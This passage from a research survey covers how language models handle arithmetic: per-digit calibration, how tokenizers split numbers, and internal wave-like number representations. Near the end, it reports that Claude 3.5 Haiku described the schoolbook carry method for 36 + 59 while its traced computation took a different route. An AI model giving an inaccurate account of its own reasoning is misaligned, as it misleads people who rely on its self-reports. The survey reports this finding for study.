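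Supplying the earlier digits should make no difference to a reasoner who multiplies the last digits. Since 2 × 2 = 4, that reasoner is already 100% sure that 592 × 392 ends in 4, so seeing the digits 23206 first can't raise its credence, and seeing wrong digits in their place shouldn't lower it. The large rises in the last column therefore suggest that the models weren't using this rule, or at least not reliably.

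Part of the rise may have come from doubt about the answer's length. Without help, the most common choice at the sixth position of 592 × 392 was to end the answer. A reasoner who has not used the rule can also learn something about the last digit from the earlier ones. For example, the digits of this product must add up to 8 more than a multiple of 9, and 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 6 = 13, so the missing digit is 4. But that check is much harder than multiplying the last digits of the two factors, 2 × 2.

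Gambardella and colleagues suggest instead that a model's internal state differs after correct and incorrect digits, and that after one mistake the model tends to make more. This would make sense for a text predictor, since a written product with one wrong digit is more likely to contain another. To separate this explanation from doubt about length, an experimenter could supply five wrong digits instead of five correct ones and see whether confidence in the 4 falls. Confidence rose for all three models at both sizes, but the exact figures are uncertain because each size had ten problems and the standard deviation was as high as 0.35 for Mistral.

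### Why the middle digits are hard

Models can learn the last digit if they train on multiplication. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 products of numbers with three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits but dropped to about 10%, no better than a guess, in the middle of the longer products. In a student project from late 2024, *Characterizing arithmetic length generalization performance in large language models*, Rai, Peddaputha and Gupta found a similar pattern in GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B without such training. Neither model got any product right once the numbers had more than three digits, but the first and last few digits of the answer were usually correct.

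Deng and colleagues explain the U by how many input digits each position in the answer depends on. They keep some of the input digits, replace the others with zeros, multiply, and count how often a given digit of the answer is still correct. For 592 × 392, keeping only the final 2s gives 4, the correct last digit. Keeping the first two digits of each number gives 590 × 390 = 230,100, which has the correct first two digits. The hundreds digit depends on all six input digits. The models first learned the positions that depend on the fewest input digits. Charton's networks similarly learned the divisors visible in a number's last digit before the others.

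Deng and colleagues conclude that the models collect shortcuts and never learn to multiply. The U-shaped accuracy curve doesn't prove this, because a network that computed the approximate size of the product and its exact last digit would produce the same curve. In either case, a model that is right about the middle digits 10% of the time should give its answers there a probability of 10%, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether it does.

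Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, tracked how a two-layer transformer learned when trained from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the units first. The network quickly learned the units, the tens and the highest digit, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits in between. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer network did no better.

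The same two-layer design could do the task after different training. In one version, Bai and colleagues started with training examples that showed the steps of each multiplication, then removed a few more steps each round until only the question and answer remained. The network then got every test product right without writing any steps. Its first layer had learned to combine pairs of digits and store the results at earlier positions in the text, where the second layer could retrieve them. In another version, the network also had to predict each column's running sum, such as the 100 in the hundreds column of 592 × 392, and its accuracy reached 99%.

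Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers directly, but the model did not learn the method through ordinary training. Bai and colleagues attribute this to long-range dependencies, because a middle digit of the product depends on many digits far away in the text. Size may still help, since they cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after ordinary training.

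In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues instead that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line, since every step of long multiplication is local. Wei arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, the network made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. Small transformers learned the single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

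The grid makes the network's task much easier because it already contains the digit products in the right places. The network also ran for about as many steps as the numbers had digits, or 4,106 for the longest. A language model that answers directly has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more steps for longer numbers. Wei's result is therefore better evidence for why written working helps than for how a direct answer could be right, and it gives no reason to expect a model to be certain of the middle digits.

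### Carries that slip by one

Addition has no digit products to combine, so the main difficulty is the carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each a sum of three long numbers. Most of its wrong digits were off by one.

Wen and colleagues' explanation uses a quantity they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the parts to the right of the hundreds column add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151. The potential is this sum in hundreds, 1.51, and the carry is its whole part, 1. They propose that the model estimates the potential with a small random error and then rounds down, so the error changes the carry only when the potential is near a whole number. The observed mistakes clustered there and were consistent with an error whose standard deviation is about 0.05. With an error of that size, a potential of 1.50 almost never leads to a wrong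 carry, one of 1.90 does so about 2% of the time, and one of 1.98 about 34% of the time.

In one example, the correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The last six digits of the three numbers being added total 899,060, which is 0.899 of a million, so the model was wrong to carry a one into the millions.

A reasoner with such a noisy estimate should be more certain of some digits than others. At an estimate of 1.98, it should give 66% to the digit for a carry of 1 and 34% to the next digit up. At 1.50, it should be practically certain of the digit for a carry of 1. Wen and colleagues found limited evidence that Qwen3-4B's scores behave this way. They pushed the model's internal state towards a higher or lower carry in four cases, which is too few to establish that its probabilities were correct. Two wrong answers with potentials close to 2 flipped after smaller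 pushes than two right answers with potentials further from 2, which suggests that the scores of the competing digits were closer together in the wrong answers.

The model's internal activity also contained information that was missing from its answers. Wen and colleagues trained two small classifiers on this activity, one to read the sum of the column's own digits and the other the carry potential. Correcting the output when it didn't match the classifiers' readings fixed 30% of the wrong digits and kept 98% of the right ones.

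Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer, though the models may still have used hidden reasoning. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that could not run code. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were what they call close carries, which means carrying from a column that adds up to 9 or failing to carry from one that adds up to 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers.

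Close-carry errors occurred almost independently. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p and makes no other errors, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so with p = 5% a model would be right on about 81% of 20-digit sums and 36% of 100-digit sums. It should assign a probability close to 100% to most of its digits and about 95% to a digit next to a close carry.

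### Wrong digits of the right parity

Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 products, ranging from single digits to three digits by four, with room for little more than the answer. The carry-noise model fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit products worse than a flat line did. But off-by-one errors made up 64% and 85% of the wrong digits in the two highest columns.

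In 92.7% of the 3,542 cases where Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was odd or even to match the correct one. A wrong digit chosen at random would match 44.4% of the time, since four of the nine wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
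| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The chance level of 44.4% may be too low a baseline. If a model misreads the tens digit of one number, the tens column of the product changes by a multiple of the other number's last digit. When that last digit is even, the parity of the product's tens digit stays the same. For random numbers, about 66% of the misreadings that alter the product's tens digit preserve its parity. The two weaker Qwen results are close to this figure, so such misreadings could explain them, but they can't explain the 92.7% result.

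Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, which fits evidence that models represent numbers partly as repeating waves. They think Llama and Gemma may show no effect because those models were too close to guessing on the larger products. But low accuracy alone doesn't remove the effect, since Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits on them still had the correct parity.

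The wording of a question doesn't reveal whether a product's tens digit is even, so Qwen3.5-2B must have done part of the calculation. A reasoner who has worked out only the digit's parity should give 20% to each of the five digits with that parity, for a log loss of ln 5 = 1.61, compared with 2.30 for equal probabilities on all ten digits. Bolton and colleagues recorded only the digits the models wrote, so their results don't show whether Qwen3.5-2B's probabilities followed this pattern.

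### What current models manage

For larger models, *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) relates accuracy to a difficulty score, which is the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of digits that aren't zero. Two four-digit numbers without zeros score 8 × 8 = 64, and two five-digit ones score 100. GPT-5.4's accuracy falls to 50% at a score of about 69, Grok 4.20's at 70 and the largest Qwen3-VL model's at 74, compared with 53 for the older GPT-4o. The paper's fitted curve for GPT-5.4 gives an accuracy of over 99% on three-digit by three-digit products, 68% on four-digit ones and less than 1% on five-digit ones.

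The models differed in how much they wrote, so these results don't cleanly measure direct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a score of 100 and began to fail only around 360, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the others. The perfect scores in sanand0's informal check, which also left room for working, are recent. In May 2025, no model in that check could multiply two nine-digit numbers.

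Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models do many kinds of task without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person about three minutes, and the task length at which frontier models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year. A person might need about three minutes to multiply two four- or five-digit numbers on paper, but the paper's estimate averages over many kinds of task, so it doesn't give a success rate for multiplication.

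None of these three tests reports the probabilities that models gave to individual digits, so they can't show whether those probabilities match accuracy. The per-digit figures for Llama 2 and Mistral come from much older models and cover only the first and last positions. Current instruction-tuned models may be overconfident, since GPT-4o gave 99.7% to one marble colour when the odds were almost even. A model that treats digits the same way would give a middle digit a probability near 100% when its computation justified only 10% or 20%.

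An experimenter with access to token probabilities can check this without a target for each position. Multiplying them, as Ansari did for random numbers, gives the probability of each whole answer. If a model gets 68% of four-digit products right in direct answers, the probabilities of the answers it writes should also average 68%. Comparing the model's average probability with its accuracy at each digit position would then show whether any excess confidence lies in the middle digits.

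## How splitting numbers into tokens changes the answers

Comparing a model's probability with its accuracy at each digit position is simple only if the model writes one digit per token, and many models read and write up to three digits per token. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, affects which patterns in a number are easy to find and how much computation the model spends on the number. In some older models, it also affected whether the answer was right.

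### Three ways to cut a number

Early tokenizers split numbers haphazardly because they gave a token to any string that was common enough in a sample of text. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that such a tokenizer may have a token for 710 but not for 711. Most newer tokenizers split numbers by a fixed rule.

| Rule | Tokens for 1234567 | Model families |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, probably Gemini 2.5 |
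| Threes from the left | 123 / 456 / 7 | GPT-4, gpt-oss, Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash |
| Threes from the right | 1 / 234 / 567 | Arcee Trinity Large |

The entries for Qwen, gpt-oss and Llama 3 come from *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), and those for Gemma and Mistral from *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). *TokDrift* (2025) groups DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 with gpt-oss, and *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's tokenizer differs from V3's only in its added special tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for splitting numbers from the right. The entry for Gemini is less certain because its source, *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025), classes Qwen3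 as a multi-digit model, contrary to the other sources.

Outsiders can count the tokens Claude uses for a number but can't see where the number is split. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) found that as a number gets longer, the token count for Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 rises at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on, which fits groups of three. Desyatirikov infers that the groups start from the left, but grouping from the right would give the same counts.

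### What each cut makes cheap

A model stores separate parameters for each token, so if 567 is a single token, the model could learn its remainder on division by 7 as a fact about that token. It would have to combine a few such facts to find the remainder of a longer number.

Cutting from the right makes this easy for some primes. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, 1000 is one less than a multiple of 7, 11 and 13. Moving a token three places to the left therefore only changes the sign of its contribution. The alternating sum of the tokens of 1234567 is

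567 − 234 + 1 = 334,

which leaves 5 on division by 7, 4 on division by 11 and 9 on division by 13, the same as 1234567 does. The plain sum, 567 + 234 + 1 = 802, gives the right remainders for 27 and 37, because 999 = 27 × 37. The last token alone is enough for 8 and 125, since 8 × 125 = 1000.

When each digit is a separate token, the last token determines whether the number is divisible by 2 or 5, the sum of the digits determines whether it is divisible by 3 or 9, and their alternating sum determines whether it is divisible by 11. Testing divisibility by 7 is harder because the digits must be multiplied by 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 in a repeating sequence from the right before they are added.

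If the tokenizer splits 1234567 from the left into 123, 456 and 7, the alternating sum is 7 − 456 + 123 = −326, which leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7 instead of 5. The correct combination is 7 + 10 × (456 − 123) = 3,337. An eight-digit number needs a multiplier of 100 instead of 10, and a nine-digit number needs none, because splitting from the left or the right gives the same tokens. The model therefore has to adjust for the number's length unless that length is a multiple of three.

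The twelve-digit numbers suggested earlier for testing primes avoid this problem. For 999,985,999,949, the alternating sum is 949 − 999 + 985 − 999 = −64, so the number is not divisible by 7, 11 or 13. Ruling out these three primes raised the target from 13.6% to 18.9%. A model could do these checks with little work, but this arithmetic is not evidence that any model does.

### Adding with and without commas

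Singh and Strouse compared splitting numbers from the left with splitting them from the right, using models that normally split from the left. OpenAI's interface accepts only text, so they inserted a comma after every third digit from the right, which forces the tokenizer to start a new token there. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 sums of two seven- to nine-digit numbers, each after eight worked examples. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%.

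Commas could also help by making numbers look more familiar, or by adding tokens, which gives the model more computation. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations on GPT-3.5. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas, even though "8#302#080" is an unfamiliar way to write a number. Using separators to group the digits from the left, or padding the sum with spaces, added tokens but didn't restore accuracy.

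Most of the errors came from sums whose answer was longer than both numbers, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Splitting the digits into threes from the right lines up the tokens: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. Splitting from the left makes the first tokens 830 and 352, which add up to 1,183 with the carry. That doesn't fit into one token, so the answer becomes 118 / 315 / 36, and the 3 moves to the second token.

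In a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of these longer answers right when the numbers were written without commas. When it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth was always wrong. The fourth digit it wrote should therefore be given about an 8% chance of being correct, slightly below the 10% for a blind guess.

Singh and Strouse blame the poor alignment between the numbers and the answer, but misalignment doesn't always cause errors. In two-thirds of the remaining problems, the two numbers had different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up with each other, yet GPT-3.5 got 94% of all the remaining problems right. The number of carries made no clear difference.

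GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the worked examples showed it how to repeat the addition problem with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the problem already had them. Using commas only in the answer helped much less.

The gap shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. No one appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often misalign long numbers, which suggests a related weakness. If Gemini does split numbers into single digits, three-digit tokens can't be the only cause of the misalignment.

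### Training with different tokens

Adding commas to a trained model's input doesn't show that training it with numbers split differently would help. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) trained models with 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, including some that split digits into groups of three from the right. Models whose tokenizers aligned more closely with the thousands boundaries tended to predict program code better, but not to score higher on Python tasks. They also tended to score lower on an English grammar test, mainly because one family of tokenizers had both poor alignment and good grammar scores. None of these tasks is arithmetic, so the results neither confirm nor refute Singh and Strouse.

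Kreitner and colleagues tested arithmetic directly in models with 117 million parameters. They also tried their own encoding, BitTokens, which turns each number into one token made from the 64 bits that computers normally use to store decimals. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Tokens of up to three digits | Single digits | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92.6% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
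| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 97.8% |
| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 98.2% |

Two older single-token encodings did much worse. xVal, which multiplies one learned vector by the number's value, got 0.2% of the additions right. FoNE, which represents a number by waves of different lengths, got 76.7% of the additions right but only 16.4% of the multiplications. Using a single token also has the drawback that the model must produce the whole answer in one step. When averaging short lists, models that wrote their answers in several tokens did far better than BitTokens.

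The same trade-off may explain why single digits beat three-digit tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that when adding 347 and 231, a model with single-digit tokens needs only the 5 at first, while one with three-digit tokens must produce 578 at once. But Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that all the models they tested had trouble adding several numbers, whatever the tokenization, because the models looked only one digit ahead for carries.

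Three-digit tokens also make a model's credences harder to measure. To find the probability a model assigns to 592 × 392 beginning with a 2, an experimenter has to add up the probabilities of 111 tokens: 2, the ten from 20 to 29 and the hundred from 200 to 299. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens can leave out much of the total.

### Why 9.11 can look bigger than 9.9

Many models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to tokenization. Tokenizers often split 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9, so the model compares 11 with 9.

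Tokenization can't fully explain why models get decimal comparisons wrong. Qwen2.5 reads one digit at a time, but in an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), its 7-billion-parameter version wrote that 11 is greater than 8 and chose 9.11 as larger than 9.8. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B also got this pair wrong in a question-and-answer format but right in a plainer one. In both formats, it correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. A model that always compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would have got all three of those pairs wrong.

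One possible reason is that 9.11 is also a date and a plausible version number, and version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. Someone who sees a 5% chance that the question is about versions should give 9.9 a 95% chance of being the expected answer. Models can also make the opposite mistake. When 16x Eval, a site that tests models, asked which version is bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11 but treated the version as a decimal in its explanation. Splitting digits into groups of three may also suit dates less well than quantities, as *TokSuite* (2025) notes. For example, splitting the year 2026 from the left gives 202 / 6.

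Other errors depend on how numbers are written. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had Llama 3 8B compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. Pairs that were close in value were not noticeably harder. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and seven smaller models only 50–70%. The models made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation, but when the notations differed, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose whichever number came second.

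How often a number appears in text may also affect the answers. Razeghi and colleagues found that the frequency of terms in the training text affected the arithmetic of GPT-J, an older open model. Singh and Strouse, who cite that work, looked for a similar effect in their own results and found no strong one. As a rough guide to frequency, they used the order in which the tokenizer had added numbers to its vocabulary.

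The plain decimal error has largely disappeared from leading models. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered correctly in Opper's polls *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?* and *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?*, the second of which uses a less famous pair. Each poll records one answer per model, with an explanation. Kreitner and colleagues provide stronger evidence from 2025. With little or no reasoning, seven models correctly picked the largest or smallest number from a short list at least 95.8% of the time. Placing a number in the correct interval was harder, and Llama 4 Maverick did so only 76% of the time. It is less clear whether 2026 models still misread version numbers or make mistakes with mixed notation.

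### Controls for the way a number is written

A tester can write the same number in four ways to find out which feature of its written form affects a model's credence. The table assumes a tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

| Written form | Tokens | Number of tokens | In line with the thousands | Usual spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123 / 456 / 7 | 3 | No | Yes |
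| 001234567 | 001 / 234 / 567 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 1,234,567 | 1 / , / 234 / , / 567 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 123,456,7 | 123 / , / 456 / , / 7 | 5 | No | No |

If the model's credence depends on alignment, the two middle rows will differ from the other two. If it depends on the number of tokens, the last two rows will differ from the first two. If it depends on unusual spelling, the second and fourth rows will differ from the first and third. A model with single-digit tokens is a useful comparison because alignment plays no part and the last three forms all have nine tokens.

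The tester should state in every prompt that commas and leading zeros don't change a number's value. The tester should also ask the model, in a separate session, to write the number in plain digits, because GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to numbers with oddly placed separators. Numbers given in words or scientific notation need the same check.

The test for primes needs numbers whose digit count isn't a multiple of three. About 3.4% of all thirteen-digit numbers are prime, compared with 12.9% of those that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and aren't divisible by 3.

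A change in credence can be justified, because a clearer format may let the model do more arithmetic. Suppose commas let it check for divisibility by 7. Its credence that a number is prime should then fall to 0 for the one in seven numbers in this group that are multiples of 7 and rise to 15.0% for the rest, which leaves the average at 12.9%. If commas instead raise the average to 20%, the model is reacting to a surface cue.

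The tester should also ask about each form twice, to see how much the answers vary when the spelling stays the same. If the differences between two forms have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, testing 400 numbers gives a standard error of 0.25 points for the average difference.

For decimals, the tester can swap the order of the two numbers, write 9.9 as 9.90 and add pairs that can't be read as dates. None of these changes should affect the answer. Asking about software versions instead should reverse the answer for 9.11 and 9.9, because version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. A model whose credence stays the same has failed to account for the switch from decimals to versions.

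## How models represent and add numbers internally

Adding commas or leading zeros to a number shows which features of its written form change a model's answer. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also look for the intermediate quantities it computes. In short sums, they have found a rough estimate of the total's size and a separate, more exact calculation of its last digit. This suggests where a model's direct answers can be trusted.

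### Reading and replacing activations

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called activations (4,096 in the open model GPT-J). Every layer adds to these numbers through two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. The MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the list.

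A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. For example, an experimenter can run the model on the numbers from 0 to 999, train a probe to predict the last digit from the activations for most of them, and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the last digit, but the model may not use it.

Patching tests whether a model uses particular activations when it adds. Suppose an experimenter runs a model on 23 + 45 and stores the activations at the token 23, then runs it on 61 + 45 but replaces the activations at 61 with the stored ones. If the answer moves from 106 towards 68, the model relies on those activations for the value of the first number. Experimenters usually measure the effect by how much the score of 68 rises. A rise of z multiplies by eᶻ the odds of 68 against any token whose score is unchanged.

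### Slow waves for size, fast waves for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained the older model GPT-2-XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then used Fourier analysis to split the scores that each layer contributed to the possible answers into regular waves. A wave with a period of 2 can raise the scores of all even answers and lower those of odd ones. A period of 10 favours answers with a particular last digit, and a period of 520 favours a broad range of nearby answers. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves were enough to pick out 108.

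To test whether the model needed these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow ones or the fast ones (those with periods of about 10 or less). The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (low frequency) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast (high frequency) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit this split between MLPs and attention. Answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit without slow waves in the MLPs, and were off by less than 6 without fast waves in attention.

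GPT-2-XL had learned the waves from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with the same design on sums alone, it developed no fast waves. It answered 94.4% of sums correctly, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller version trained this way answered only 54% correctly, but 100% when it started with the number tokens' activations from a model trained on text.

### Adding by turning dials

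Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models that had no extra training on sums: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They proposed a formula for the activations h(a) that represent a number a from 0 to 99:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The bracket is a column of nine values. The matrix C, which is fitted at each layer, converts these values into the model's full list of activations. With only one sine and cosine pair, the formula would trace an ordinary helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, with the first term, a, as the height. The full version has four circles that share one height, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalised helix.

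Each circle works like a dial. On the dial with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 36 points to 216° and 59 to 324° (after dropping full turns). To add the numbers, one adds the angles. The total is 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is five steps of 36°, so the sum ends in 5. The other terms work as follows:

| Term | 36 | 59 | Combined | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
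| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |
| Height | 36 | 59 | 95 | About 95, so not 195 |

The last two rows would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the dial with period 100, so an error of 5° would give the wrong number. The same error is harmless on the dial with period 10. Height alone is even less reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a straight line closely fitted GPT-J's activations for the numbers (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

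A model stores the sines and cosines of angles, not the angles themselves, so to add two angles it has to combine their sines and cosines. One candidate method is the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For 216° and 324°, it gives (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −1, the cosine of 180°.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix by patching in the fitted values instead of the real activations. In GPT-J, patching in the real activations for the first number raised the right answer's score by 8.34 at the most effective layer.

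| Patched in | Rise in the right answer's score | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the height | 6.83 | 82% |
| General nine-part summary | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The general summary uses the nine directions in which the activations vary most, so it is a demanding comparison. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no effect. For multiplying by 1.5, however, the helix restored only 66% of the effect, while the general summary restored 85%, so the activations also contain something that the helix formula does not capture.

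Further patching in GPT-J showed that attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly copies the two helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the angles, so the model's use of the identity remains a conjecture. The helix of the sum fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models.

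GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with a periodic representation of numbers. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these errors come from the last step, where the wave with period 10 also raises the scores of numbers 10 above and below the right one. Failed carries don't explain the pattern, because the answers that were 10 too low were no more likely than other mistakes to come from sums that needed a carry.

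### The two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, researchers replace the model's MLPs with more interpretable components trained to imitate them. They then graph how these components, called features, affect one another and the answer.

The graph has two main paths, one approximate and one exact. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the estimate can be wrong by a few units without changing the answer, as long as the last digit is right.

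The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside sums. It becomes active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, just before the year. The journal's year is its volume number plus 1,959, so the next number should be 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do addition without such guidance. The tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so it can't rule out some carrying. Still, the mismatch between the model's explanation and the traced computation is a reason not to rely on a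 model's account of how it judged a number to be prime.

### One procedure or many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a general procedure. They studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to explain most of the correct answers for each operation.

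In an automatic test, 91% of these important neurons matched at least one recognisable rule. One neuron became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or when the result had a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Each rule only narrows down the answer, and the right number gets the highest score because it satisfies the most rules.

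Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but together those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. The mistakes therefore came more from weak support for the right answer than from missing rules.

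The two accounts are largely compatible. The helix describes how the model stores numbers, while the rules describe what its neurons do with them. A neuron that responds only to one side of the dial with period 2 would look exactly like a rule for even numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of waves, and these approximations kept about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. Claude's graph for 36 + 59 also contains both kinds of element, with ranges on one path and last digits on the other.

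Accounts differ over whether the model combines two numbers with a general procedure, which would add any two angles in the same way, or with a table, which needs a separate entry for each pair of last digits. Switching off single rules causes uneven damage, which favours separate entries, as does the feature for 6 + 9. However, the AI research company Goodfire found that Llama-3.1-8B computes which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting the result to February. The model appears to use the same addition mechanism for several such tasks, so its rules are at least not specific to one kind of question. The evidence so far fits a shared wave-like code that many partial rules use as input and output.

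All of these experiments used short numbers, and in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama each number was a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that use one token per digit may work differently.

### Which remainders models learn

The wave-like code is common across language models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves could recover the value of almost any number from 0 to 999 from its initial activations. Among the models tested, only OLMo 2 32B lacked a clear wave pattern. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families all had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

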